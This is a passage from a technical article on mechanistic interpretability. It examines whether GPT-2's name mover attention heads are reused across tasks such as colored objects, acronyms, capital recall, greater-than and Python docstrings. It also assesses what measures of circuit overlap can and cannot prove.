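The researchers varied three components together, one from head 7.9 and two from 8.6. They tried values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10 for each, and recorded which object 9.9 attended to most at every point in this three-dimensional space. Each object on the list had its own region, and the regions followed the order of the list regardless of what the objects were. As the list grew, the regions in the middle shrank, and at around 9 or 10 objects they began to break up.

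Setting the components to the region for the right answer raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. On eight-object lists, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four objects. As in the repair, the researchers supplied the answer, this time as a position on the list. The result shows that the movers can use the channel to select among several items of a new kind. It also suggests that crowding contributes to their failure on long lists, but crowding is only part of the explanation, since the right signal greatly improved accuracy on short lists too.

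Work on larger models points to a similar limit on position signals. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on questions like "Who loves pie?" after a list of people and foods. When the list had 20 groups of three linked items, position worked well for the first and last groups but became imprecise in the middle, where it accounted for only about 20% of one Gemma model's answers. The models compensated by also using the word in the question, such as "pie", and a direct pointer to the answer. These experiments support the idea that position signals become crowded, but they didn't examine mover heads, so they don't show that the same channel exists in those models.

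### One mover, different signals

Even within IOI, a mover head doesn't always receive the same input. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt, refining a method from *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025). The refined method splits the output of every earlier component along the directions that a head's query-key matrix reads, then removes the most influential pieces until the head no longer attends to its original target word.

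In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to whether the indirect object or the subject came first. Head 9.9 was in both groups, but the signals reaching it at the last position pointed in largely opposite directions. This is partly what we would expect from the one-dimensional channel in *Talking Heads*, where avoiding the first name and avoiding the second correspond to opposite ends of a line.

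But the difference seems to be more than a change of sign. When the indirect object comes second, four heads mark it with a feature that an AI model described as the second item in a parallel pair, and head 9.9 matches on that feature. When it comes first, the match relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions are only suggestive, but the separation into two groups doesn't depend on them.

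They also traced IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in the multilingual model mGPT. The model used many of the same components across languages. The signals grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese overlapping most.

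## Which other tasks use these heads, and where does the reuse stop?

In both IOI and colored objects, the answer is a single word in the prompt, and the mover heads pick it out from a few similar words. Researchers have also looked for these heads in tasks much more similar to IOI than colored objects is, and in tasks much less similar. The less a task resembles IOI, the fewer heads it shares with it, but which heads it doesn't use depends on which step of the task has changed.

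### Prompts in which both names repeat

The IOI circuit appears to find the name that repeats, turn attention away from it and copy the other one. Adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary was happy", before John gives the drink makes both names repeat, so this rule leaves no name to copy. Wang and colleagues tried similar prompts in their original study, and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability on 23.4% of them, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts. When the added sentence mentioned the subject instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone doesn't explain the errors.

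So repeating the second name hurts the model's performance, as the circuit predicts, but the rule doesn't explain why the model is still right about three times in four. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. On 200 of their own prompts with both names repeated, the average logit difference was 2.12, compared with 3.48 on ordinary prompts. A difference of 2.12 means "Mary" gets about 89% of the probability the two names share. With a third mention of Mary, the logit difference fell to 1.23.

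The original circuit did better than the full model on these prompts. When the researchers knocked out everything except its 26 heads and 110 connections, the logit difference was 2.72 with two mentions of Mary and 3.17 with three. The improvement was an artefact of the knockout. On ordinary prompts only John repeats, so the circuit includes the connections that carry John's repetition to the duplicate-token heads, but not the equivalent ones for Mary. Isolating the circuit therefore removes the evidence that Mary repeats too, and the inhibition heads steer the movers away from John but not Mary. This effect, which the researchers call "S2 hacking", happens only in the isolated circuit, so the high scores don't show how GPT-2 small solves the prompts.

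To find out what the model does, they ran path patching again. The same movers had the largest direct effects on the logits, no new mover stood out, and the same four inhibition heads had the largest effects on the movers' queries. But the circuit needed ten more connections to carry Mary's second mention to three duplicate-token heads and two previous-token heads, and another ten for her third mention. With these additions it reproduced just under 80% of the model's logit difference. The new connections lower the circuit's score because they also lead the inhibition heads to steer the movers away from Mary. The full model has the same weakness, so adding them makes the circuit a better explanation.

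Nainani and colleagues report that the ordinary circuit and the circuit for prompts that mention Mary twice share all 26 heads and 92% of the connections (110 of 120). The complete overlap in heads is partly a result of their method, since they started from the 26 heads and added to them. Path patching provides stronger evidence because it covered every head in the model and identified the same mover and inhibition heads.

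They explain only part of how the model still favors the right name. Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to the second "John" even when "Mary" repeats as well, whereas 8.6 attends about equally to both. The model also does better when the indirect object comes first in the prompt. Previous-token head 2.2 may contribute, because it responds mostly to whichever name came first.

The heads therefore perform the same functions in a case that the three-step description of the algorithm doesn't cover. But the movers are still copying names in sentences about giving, so the result can't show whether they are specialized for names.

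### From names to letters

*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) studies a task less like IOI, in which the model should complete prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (" with "WVZ". It also uses GPT-2 small, so we can compare its heads with those in the original IOI circuit by head number.

The 800 prompts use unlikely combinations of words, which rules out memorised acronyms. GPT-2's tokenizer splits each word into its capital letter and the rest, so the model has to predict three single-letter tokens, one at a time. On average, the right letter scored 2.22 logits higher than the highest-scoring wrong letter.

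The researchers used activation patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on an altered prompt. Unlike path patching, this also counts effects that pass through later heads. When they changed the word whose initial came next, heads 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4 mattered for all three letters. These "letter mover" heads attend to that word's capital letter. Four other heads bring in information about the preceding word. When the researchers kept these eight heads and replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model performed the task as well as the full model or slightly better.

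| Head in GPT-2 small | Role on IOI | Role on acronyms |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Main mover | Letter mover |
| 10.10 | Backup mover | Letter mover |
| 8.11, 11.4 | Not in the circuit | Letter movers |
| 9.6, 10.0 | Main movers | Not in the circuit |
| 2.2, 4.11 | Previous-token heads | Previous-token heads |
| 5.8 | Weak induction head | Brings information about the preceding word to the last position |
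| 1.0 | Not in the circuit | Approximate previous-token head |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Inhibition heads | Not in the circuit |

Five of the eight acronym heads also belong to the IOI circuit. The Jaccard overlap is only 5/29, or 17%, mainly because the IOI circuit is much larger. Among the copying heads, 9.9 and 10.10 are clearly not specific to names. But two of the three main name movers have no significant role in the acronym task, and two of the four letter movers have none in IOI.

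Head 8.11 is the most informative of these. Adding it to an otherwise empty circuit raised the logit difference for the third letter from about −1 to 2, so it matters a great deal for acronyms. It can also copy names: Elhelo and Geva calculated from its weights that, for 88% of names, the token it promotes most is the name itself. When they measured its output on real prompts, it promoted the name in only 23% of cases after "This is a document about", but in 92% of cases when the prompt gave examples of names being repeated. So 8.11 could in principle serve as a name mover, but it does so only in some contexts.

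By the same test on the weights, 24 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small can copy names. The IOI circuit includes only those that this task uses, so membership in the circuit is a poor guide to what a head can do.

The evidence that each letter mover copies letters on its own is a little weaker. When García-Carrasco and colleagues ran the letters through the value-output matrix of head 8.11, the outputs matched the inputs only weakly. The match became clear when they added the matrices of all four letter movers. But on real prompts, the more head 8.11 attended to the correct letter, the more strongly it wrote in that letter's direction. The copying is also inexact, because the heads read a capital letter with a space before it and promote the same letter without the space, which is a different token in GPT-2's vocabulary.

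As in the colored-objects task, different heads steer the movers, and none of the four inhibition heads is in the acronym circuit. The letter movers use the previous letter of the acronym to find the next word. No letter comes before the first one, so there they have to rely on position. García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped the position encodings of the first and third words, which barely changed where head 8.11 attended. But when they also swapped how much earlier heads attended from those two words to the start of the text, 8.11 switched its attention from the first word to the third. Attention to the start of the text generally falls as the text goes on, so later heads can use it as a rough measure of position.

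### When the answer is not in the prompt

In all the tasks so far, the answer appears in the text, apart from a possible difference in spacing. The prompt "The capital of France is" doesn't contain its answer, "Paris", and a head that could only repeat the word it attends to would produce "France" instead.

Merullo and colleagues nevertheless expected mover heads to take part. Earlier research had suggested that models recall facts in two steps: the first MLPs add information about the country at its position in the text, and later attention heads extract the part needed to answer the question. If so, "Paris" would already be stored in some form at "France", and a mover head could copy it from there.

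The circuit that GPT-2 medium uses to recall a country's capital has 16 components, according to tracing with 200 pairs of prompts about 47 countries. Nine are MLPs, which process the vector at the country's position. The first MLP in the model matters most. The other seven are heads that attend from "is" to the country, such as "France", and raise the logit of its capital, "Paris". Four of these heads (16.2, 19.15, 20.6 and 20.12) are also movers on both IOI and colored objects. Two more movers from those tasks, 15.14 and 17.4, contribute less here. The ranking of heads therefore differs a lot from the one for colored objects, where 15.14 has by far the largest effect.

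This circuit has no counterpart to the heads that detect a repetition or steer the mover heads on IOI. This is unsurprising because the prompt contains no repetition and only one country name.

The definition of a mover head covers heads like these, because it includes raising the score of something stored at the attended position. But copying is much harder to test here than with names, where we can check whether the head's output matches its input. When a head attends to "France" and raises the score of "Paris", the MLPs may have already written "Paris" into the vector at "France", in which case the head only has to move it. Or the head's own value-output matrix may turn "France" into "Paris", in which case the head stores part of the fact.

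Elhelo and Geva's test on the weights gives some evidence for the second explanation, because it involves no MLPs. In the version for capitals, they checked whether a country's capital was among the ten tokens that a head promoted most. All the heads that Merullo and colleagues identified in the capitals circuit passed, along with 15 others. However, a head needs to succeed on only 15% of countries to pass, so the MLPs could still contribute a lot.

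When Elhelo and Geva removed the 38 heads in GPT-2 XL that scored highest on this test, accuracy on capitals fell from 88% to zero. Removing random heads lowered it only to 86%. This confirms that the high-scoring heads are necessary, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because removing a head blocks both what it transports and what its weights add.

Many of the movers for IOI and colored objects in GPT-2 medium pass other tests of this kind. The same matrices that map a name to itself can map a country to its capital or its language, or a year to the next one. Such a head might be a general copier that also stores some facts, or it might equally be a collection of separate mappings, one of which maps each name to itself.

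Counts from GPT-2 XL fit the second description better, since 71 heads pass the test for copying names but only 35 pass the same test for a list of ordinary words. If most name-copying heads copied whatever they attended to, we would expect the two counts to be closer. This evidence is only suggestive, because the exact counts depend on the threshold and the words tested.

### A calculation on copied digits

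For their other comparison, Merullo and colleagues use a task in which repeating the attended token would be a mistake. The prompt is a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model has to complete the year with a two-digit number higher than 32.

In GPT-2 medium, this circuit has nine heads and nine MLPs. Several of the heads attend from the last "17" to the "32" that followed the first "17". The later MLPs then contribute most to favoring higher numbers. One of these heads is 14.14, which is a mover head in the colored objects task. If it copies here, it copies an input to the comparison, not the answer.

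The greater-than circuit shares 4 of its 18 components with colored objects (22%) and 3 with IOI (17%). All three tasks use induction heads 6.15, 7.2 and 9.9. (This 9.9 is in GPT-2 medium and is unrelated to name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small.) The researchers count the fourth component, 14.14, only for colored objects, but elsewhere in the paper they list it among the IOI movers with the strongest effects. Counting it for both would raise the IOI figure to 22%.

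IOI shares the heads that detect a repetition with the greater-than task, and some of the heads that produce the answer with the capitals task.

### From "virtually no overlap" to more than half

Merullo and colleagues' preliminary finding was "virtually no overlap" between IOI and tasks like these, but in their fuller analysis, four of the seven heads that deliver the capital are shared with IOI. These descriptions can both be fair, depending on what one counts, although they seem to conflict.

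| Measure | Capitals and IOI | Greater-than and IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared components | 4 | 3 |
| Share of the new task's heads | 4/7 = 57% | 3/9 = 33% |
| Share of the new task's whole circuit | 4/16 = 25% | 3/18 = 17% |
| Jaccard overlap with the 29 IOI heads | 4/41 ≈ 10% | 3/44 ≈ 7% |

The first percentage for capitals covers only the step that delivers the answer. The next row adds the nine MLPs, which could not have matched because the researchers traced the IOI and color circuits only through attention heads. Even if all seven heads had been shared, the overlap would have been only 7/16, or 44%. The 25% therefore reflects both that some movers are shared and that recalling a capital relies heavily on MLPs.

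The last row also counts everything in the IOI circuit that the new task doesn't use. It is the only row comparable with the 78% for IOI and colored objects, because both are Jaccard overlaps. On this measure, overlap falls from 78% for a similar task to about 10% for a distant one, so "virtually no overlap" is a reasonable summary. But the four out of seven is more informative about whether mover heads work outside IOI.

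### Lists and linked facts in newer models

Recent work on larger models studies tasks that look like extensions of IOI and colored objects, such as finding an item in a list or working out which person goes with which food. Because the models are different, these results can show that a role or an algorithm recurs, but not that GPT-2's mover heads are general.

The evidence that the heads' role generalizes across tasks is encouraging. For example, the filter heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues found in Llama-70B do something similar for many lists to what content gatherers and movers do together for colors.

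Gur-Arieh and colleagues give a more detailed account of how models retrieve linked items, and one part of it closely resembles the color circuit. Suppose the prompt is "Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" The model processes text from left to right, so the vector at "Ann" can't contain the information that she is linked to pie, which comes later. The vector at the first "pie" can contain a pointer back to "Ann", but to use it, the model has to get from "pie" in the question to the first "pie".

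The researchers tested this by blocking attention from the word in the question to individual words in the list. The pointer reached the question through the earlier occurrence of the same word and the token just after it. Blocking attention to the other items in the same group had no effect. In GPT-2 medium, duplicate-token and induction heads attend to these same two tokens when they connect "pencil" in the question with "pencil" in the list.

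The model can use a simpler route when the question is what Ann loves. The answer now comes after her name, so the model can store the link to Ann at "pie", and the name in the question is enough to find it. Blocking attention from that name to the answer in every layer still left accuracy at 86%.

These experiments block connections between positions, so they support a shared algorithm (use a repeated word to find what is linked to it) but don't show which heads carry it out.

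Heads may also be less likely to serve several purposes in newer models. Elhelo and Geva grouped 20 simple operations into four categories: factual knowledge, grammar and word relations, translation, and algorithmic operations such as copying. Of the heads that performed at least one operation, 38% worked in more than one category in GPT-2 XL, 20% in Pythia 12B and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. The cause is unclear, because the models differ in vocabulary and architecture as well as size, and the researchers used a looser criterion for Llama. But the trend is a reason not to assume that a head that copies names in a large model also recalls capitals.

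Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, use a stricter test of reuse than comparing two circuits. They choose heads on one task, then ablate the same heads on another. The first task uses long strings of the letters B and C, and they measure how the proportion of each letter shifts Pythia-410M's preference between two answer words. In the second, the model reads 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and must judge whether more of them support one state than the other.

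Ablating eight heads chosen only on the letter strings also lowered accuracy on the reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. These are not mover heads, and both tasks had "yes" and "no" as the possible answers, so some of the effect may come from heads that simply make those two words more or less likely. But the same design would work well for movers. Researchers could choose them on IOI, ablate them on capitals and count how many correct answers the model loses.

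Li and colleagues also found that reordering the same letters can be enough to stop heads from transferring at all. They chose eight heads on one arrangement of the letters, such as one with all the Bs first, and tested how well replacing those heads' outputs reproduced the effect on another arrangement. The results ranged from 0.89 down to −0.84, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than leaving the model alone.

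## How much does overlap between circuits prove?

In GPT-2 medium, the circuits for IOI and colored objects share 25 attention heads. To judge whether that is a lot, we need to know how many heads two unrelated circuits would share. Chance is the easiest baseline to work out. If we draw one set of 29 heads and another of 28 at random from the model's 384, we expect them to share

$$\frac{29 \times 28}{384} \approx 2.1$$

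heads, which is a Jaccard overlap of about 4%.

Drawing heads from the whole model makes this baseline too low, because important heads tend to cluster in certain layers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which compares the heads behind sycophancy and lying, therefore also uses a baseline that shuffles heads only within layers. Merullo and colleagues report no such baseline, but we can estimate one. Chance would give about four shared heads if only half of GPT-2 medium's heads were eligible, and eight or nine if only a quarter were, so it doesn't explain the 25 shared heads.

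But a random set of heads has no function, so beating it rules out very little. Some heads may matter for almost any task, and two circuits could share those and have nothing else in common. The two tasks that Merullo and colleagues expected to differ from IOI give a better idea of how common such heads are. Leaving out MLPs, the counts are:

| Task compared with IOI | Heads in its circuit | Shared with IOI | Expected by chance |
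|---|---|---|---|
| Colored objects | 28 | 25 | 2.1 |
| Capitals | 7 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Greater-than | 9 | 3 | 0.7 |

Even the two distant tasks share more heads with IOI than chance predicts. Random draws would match the result for capitals less than once in a thousand tries, and the result for greater-than about once in 40. So some of the 25 heads that IOI shares with colored objects would probably turn up in the circuits for quite different tasks. But if the color circuit shared heads with IOI at the same rate as the capitals circuit, they would have only 16 in common. The nine additional heads suggest that IOI and colored objects are more closely related, although the capitals rate is very imprecise because it is estimated from seven heads.

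### The same heads can give many percentages

The figure of 78% depends on what we count:

| What we count | Calculation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| All heads in either circuit | 25/32 | 78% |
| Share of the IOI circuit | 25/29 | 86% |
| Share of the color circuit | 25/28 | 89% |
| Everything except inhibition and content gatherer heads | 25/26 | 96% |
| Only inhibition and content gatherer heads | 0/6 | 0% |
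| All heads, plus those that steer the negative mover | 25/35 | 71% |

The last row depends on which steps the researchers chose to trace. They found three heads that steer the negative mover on IOI but didn't count that steering as a step of the circuit. The 71% is based on the assumption that none of the three heads is already in either circuit.

The denominator matters most when the circuits differ in size. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) divides the overlap by the size of the smaller circuit. By that measure, the acronym circuit in GPT-2 small has a 63% overlap with the IOI circuit, because five of the acronym circuit's eight heads are also in the IOI circuit. The Jaccard overlap, which measures how similar the two circuits are as a whole, is 17%. The 63% figure measures only how much of the smaller circuit also serves IOI.

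The importance cutoff can matter just as much. Merullo and colleagues chose their 2% cutoff to fit the heads they had already judged important, and they don't report the overlap at other cutoffs. Li and Subramani do vary the cutoff. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they find that the IOI circuit and another task's circuit share an average of 40% of their combined components with the top 5% of components kept, 80% with the top 10%, and 54% with the top 20%.

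Ties in the ranking can also inflate an overlap. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models to predict the next step of a logical proof. They then compared the ten most important heads in a normal model and in one with most of its weights held at zero. The overlap was high when they used a fixed rule to break ties between heads, but fell sharply when they broke ties at random. Path patching effects rarely tie, so this problem is unlikely to affect the 78% overlap.

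Merullo and colleagues caution in an appendix that quantifying the similarity of two circuits is a very complex problem, which they don't try to solve fully. They also say that working with three steps made it easier to assign a similarity, and that an analysis with a different purpose might produce different numbers.

### Do circuits harm their own task most?

Li and Subramani raise a more serious objection. A component may appear in two circuits because the tasks share an algorithm, or because the model needs it for every task. They argue that studies of circuit reuse, including the one on colored objects, don't distinguish between these cases.

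They tested this on six tasks: IOI, two-digit addition, logical expressions, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. The five models have 2 to 4 billion parameters and come from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

Patching every component separately would be slow, so the researchers used two faster approximations called EAP-IG and RelP. Both multiply the change in a component's output between two prompts by an estimate of how sensitive the answer's score is to that output, but they estimate the sensitivity differently. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers kept the top 10% of components. A task's circuit consists of the components kept on at least half of the prompts.

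The researchers then set each circuit's output to zero and measured the loss of accuracy on every task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when they ablate the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 50 points on average. The gap is then 10 points. A gap near zero means that a task depends no more on its own circuit than on other tasks' circuits.

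| Units in the circuits | Average gap with EAP-IG | Average gap with RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are therefore barely specific to their tasks. Most of the 5.4-point gap comes from the two Gemma models, which have gaps of about 13 points each, while the other three models have gaps close to zero. The results are similar when the researchers replace outputs with averages instead of zeros. Circuits of neurons are much more specific, except on IOI, where ablating the task's neuron circuit leaves accuracy unchanged.

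The overlaps help explain the small gaps. Changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks for two different tasks have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task in the same model have an overlap of only 0.23.

This is a problem for any claim that relies on a single method, as the 78% overlap does. It also means we can't treat 0.56 as the normal overlap between two tasks and conclude that 78% is only moderately high, because Merullo and colleagues used path patching, a different cutoff and a different kind of model.

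### How far does this apply to mover heads?

Li and Subramani count attention heads and MLP blocks together when they measure overlap, and most of the components that the circuits share are MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components that belong to the circuits for all six tasks are MLP blocks.

High overlap is almost unavoidable in the Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and the top 10% of its components on an average IOI prompt contains 22 of them and only about two attention heads. The same is true of the color questions. Any two sets of 22 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 18, whatever the tasks are. Setting that many MLP blocks to zero would also probably ruin performance on any task, so the specificity gap would be small even if every attention head served only one task.

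Attention heads make up a larger share of the Llama circuits, and these circuits overlap less. In Llama-3.2-3B, heads make up about two thirds of the IOI circuit. At the same 10% cutoff, that circuit and another task's circuit share an average of 31% of their combined components.

Merullo and colleagues calculated the 78% overlap from attention heads alone, so shared MLP blocks can't explain it. They also found far less overlap in two comparison tasks. But this comparison is limited because a small circuit can't have a high Jaccard overlap with a large one. Even if all seven heads in the capitals circuit were also in the 29-head IOI circuit, the overlap would be only 24%. The actual overlap for heads alone is 4/32, or about 13%.

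Other work suggests that unrelated tasks don't always share most of their circuits. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found limited overlap between circuits for arithmetic and language tasks. Circuits from one group also performed poorly on the other group's tasks, and the pattern was broadly stable across five models.

The main mover heads copy the attended word in both tasks, which we wouldn't expect if every task needed them for some other purpose. The repair experiment is stronger evidence than the overlap because it tests whether the movers respond to inhibition as their role in IOI predicts.

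The objection is stronger for the heads that detect repetition. These make up a large part of the 25 shared heads, and the three heads that greater-than shares with IOI are all induction heads. They may well be useful whenever a prompt contains a repeated word. That would make them general, but sharing them would then be weak evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm.

Three attention heads belong to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. One of them, 4.10, gives 76% of its attention to the marker that begins the text, so it probably does very little in these tasks. Another, 15.18, gives 47% of its attention to the names in IOI, 47% to the true and false values in the logic task, and 34% to the digits in addition. A general mover or content gatherer might behave this way, but Li and Subramani examined only where the head attends, not what it writes.

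They also offer a more favorable reading of their results. Low specificity is a failure only if every task should have its own circuit. Training may instead produce operations that serve many tasks, such as retrieving a word from the text, which could partly explain why models can handle new situations. On this view, the shared components are worth studying in themselves.

If mover heads are general copying components, ablating the ones found on IOI should also harm other copying tasks, so a small specificity gap among copying tasks would support the claim. But the same ablation should do much less harm to tasks that don't require copying.

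### Does overlap predict performance or transfer?

If overlap reflects shared computation, it should help predict how well a model handles a new version of a task. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested this with sums such as "44 + 22" written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy across 13 models was 87% for digits, 36% for English, 18% for Spanish and 7% for Italian.

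They defined each circuit as the top 1% of MLP neurons and measured its overlap with the model's circuit for digits. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the correlation for Italian (0.47) was not statistically significant. The overlaps were small, averaging 0.145 for English. This is far below the 78%, but almost 30 times what chance would give for two sets of this size.

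The same relationship held for individual sums. When a model made little use of its digit circuit, its answer was nearly always wrong, but heavy use didn't guarantee a right answer. De Varda and colleagues also copied the circuit's activity from one prompt into another. The size of the resulting shift in the model's preference predicted correct answers much better than the shift from copying random neurons in the same layers. These results concern neurons, and they don't identify the algorithm the neurons carry out. But using mover heads doesn't guarantee a right answer either, since GPT-2 medium uses them on colored objects and still gets half of the answers wrong.

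In letter-string experiments on Pythia-410M, Li and colleagues selected attention heads while measuring the model's preference between "various" and "successful", then changed the two answer words. With "yes" and "no", a newly selected set of heads overlapped with the original set by 0.61. Ablating the original heads removed 77% of the effect of the letters, compared with 81% for the new ones. With "cat" and "dog", the overlap was only 0.24, and ablating the original heads removed 38% of the effect, compared with 64% for the new ones. In these two tests, the original heads transferred better where the overlap was higher.

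The relationship was much weaker when Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared variants of four tasks, including IOI with a third person or with letters instead of names. They found a circuit for one variant and measured how much of the model's logit difference it reproduced on another. This time they measured overlap between connections rather than components. Among 136 pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 when each circuit worked on the other's variant, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did.

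An overlap of about a half is weak evidence of whether a circuit will transfer. Of the 21 pairs of IOI variants, only three transferred in both directions, and none of those three was in GPT-2 small. But overlap and transfer fell together in one group of closely matched prompts that differed only in the position of the item in question. Overlap seems more useful for ranking closely related cases under one method than as an absolute measure.

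Low overlap can be misleading too. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from Pythia models for a task that requires repeating a token from earlier in the text. They varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but the connections unique to one frequency group also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

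The researchers also trained small models to check that their tests could detect a real difference. The models learned to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another, and the tests correctly distinguished the two mechanisms.

*Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) reports a similar result across different tasks. In a Qwen model, circuits for cyclic sequences, such as weekdays and musical notes, had little overlap, but interventions could still use information from one task to partly repair another. So even when two tasks use different heads, those heads may share a role or algorithm.

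### Controls for a claim of mover reuse

A convincing claim that a model reuses its mover heads needs several controls, and the colored-objects study includes only some of them.

| Control | What it helps rule out | Included for IOI and colored objects? |
|---|---|---|
| Trace unrelated tasks with the same method, and compare only heads | Heads that almost every task needs | Partly, through capitals and greater-than |
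| Repeat the search with another discovery method | A result that depends on one method | No |
| Check where each shared head attends and what it writes | One head doing different jobs | Yes, for the main movers |
| Use tasks with different answer words | Heads that only favor certain words | Yes, names and colors |
| Select movers on IOI and ablate the same set on colors | Circuits that look alike but don't transfer | No |
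| Ablate random heads from the same layers | General damage from any ablation | Only a similar test for content gatherers |

The most useful missing control is to select the movers on one task and ablate those same heads on the other, as Li and colleagues did with letter strings and written reports. Ablating the heads selected on letter strings reduced accuracy on the reports by 8.2 points, while ablating eight heads selected on the reports themselves reduced it by 15.2. The transferred heads therefore had about half the effect of the task's own. Only searching for heads again on the reports would have shown that the task has important heads, but not how much the original ones matter there.

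IOI and colored objects would suit this test well. The answers are names in IOI and colors in colored objects, so heads that simply make certain answers more likely are unlikely to explain a transfer between the tasks.

Random heads should come from layers similar to those of the selected heads, because damage to late layers may affect the answer more directly. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting information, compares each selected set of five heads with ten random sets from the upper half of the model. Ablating the selected mover heads on a task that requires no copying would also help.

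Ablation alone could still underestimate the movers' importance. Removing the main movers in GPT-2 small barely affects even IOI, so a small effect on the colors task wouldn't show that the movers are unimportant there. Researchers could also replace the movers' outputs with those from a prompt that has a different answer and check whether the model's answer changes.

Swapping groups of heads between circuits can test whether different heads have the same function. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* tries this with the circuits for two ways of telling a model what is in a box. The two circuits overlapped little in their final group of heads, but patching that group from one circuit to the other preserved the right answers better than patching any other group did.

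## Are the argument movers in code docstrings the same kind of head?

Most of the evidence so far comes from GPT-2 models working on English text. A much smaller model has heads that do a similar job in Python code, copying the names of a function's arguments. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, called them argument mover heads and said they resemble the name movers.

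The model, attn-only-4l, has four layers of eight heads each, no MLPs, and a 512-dimensional residual stream. It is not a version of GPT-2. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, trained it on 22 billion tokens of English text and code, about 4 billion of them Python.

### The docstring task

A docstring is a description at the top of a Python function. In one common style, it lists the function's arguments in order, each after the marker ":param". A prompt for the task could look like this:

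```
def save(self, mode, color, load, size, files, last):
    """short river table

    :param load: green chair
    :param size: early window
    :param
```

The next word should be "files", because it follows "size" in the function's "def" line. The argument names and descriptions are random words, so the model can't work out the answer from what the function does.

On ordinary prompts, without the extra arguments "mode" and "color", the model predicts the right argument about 75% of the time. But there are at least three ways to solve those prompts:

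- Find the last documented argument in the definition and predict the one after it.
- Count the lines of the docstring and predict the argument with the same number.
- Rule out the arguments that have already appeared twice and predict the earliest one left.

The last method is close to what the IOI circuit does. Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly certain that the model uses the first two to some degree. To study the first on its own, they added arguments to the definition to make the other methods fail. In the example, counting lines now leads to "load" and ruling out repeats leads to "mode".

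Accuracy on these harder prompts is 56%, compared with 17% for guessing. The average logit difference between the right argument and the highest-scoring wrong one is only 0.5, so the model does this task fairly badly.

### How the argument movers find the answer

The three arguments are A ("load"), B ("size") and C ("files"). Heimersheim and Janiak ran the model on altered prompts and inserted the resulting activations into the original run, one position or head at a time. They altered C in the definition, then A and B in the definition, then A and B in the docstring, so that they could follow the answer, C, and the two copies of B separately. Altering A had little effect, so the model relies mainly on B.

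The circuit works as follows:

1. In the definition, head 1.4 attends from the comma after B back to B and writes B's identity at the comma.
2. Head 2.0 attends from C to that comma and writes B's identity at C. The vector at C now encodes both "files" and the fact that "size" came before it.
3. In the docstring, head 0.2 writes at B that the token before it was "param".
4. Head 1.4 attends from the final "param" to B, because B followed an earlier "param", and writes B's identity at the last position.
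5. Argument movers 3.0 and 3.6 match B's identity at the last position with B's identity at C. They attend to C and copy it into the prediction.

The evidence for head 0.2 is weaker than for the others. Changing the argument names doesn't change the word "param", so the main experiments couldn't detect this head. Heimersheim and Janiak identified it from its attention pattern and a quick extra test.

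Step 4 also requires something to make head 1.4 attend more to B than to A, since both follow a "param". Swapping the position encodings of A and B barely changed where head 1.4 attended, but swapping head 0.4's attention patterns at those two positions made it attend more to A. Head 0.4 seems to supply the position information through its attention to the start of the text, the same cue that the letter movers in GPT-2 small use for acronyms.

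The match in step 5 is far from perfect. The argument movers attend to every argument in the definition, and only about twice as much to C as to the others. This is consistent with the small logit difference.

### Similar copying, different selection

| | Name movers on IOI | Argument movers on docstrings |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | attn-only-4l |
| Heads | 9.9, 9.6, 10.0 | 3.0, 3.6 |
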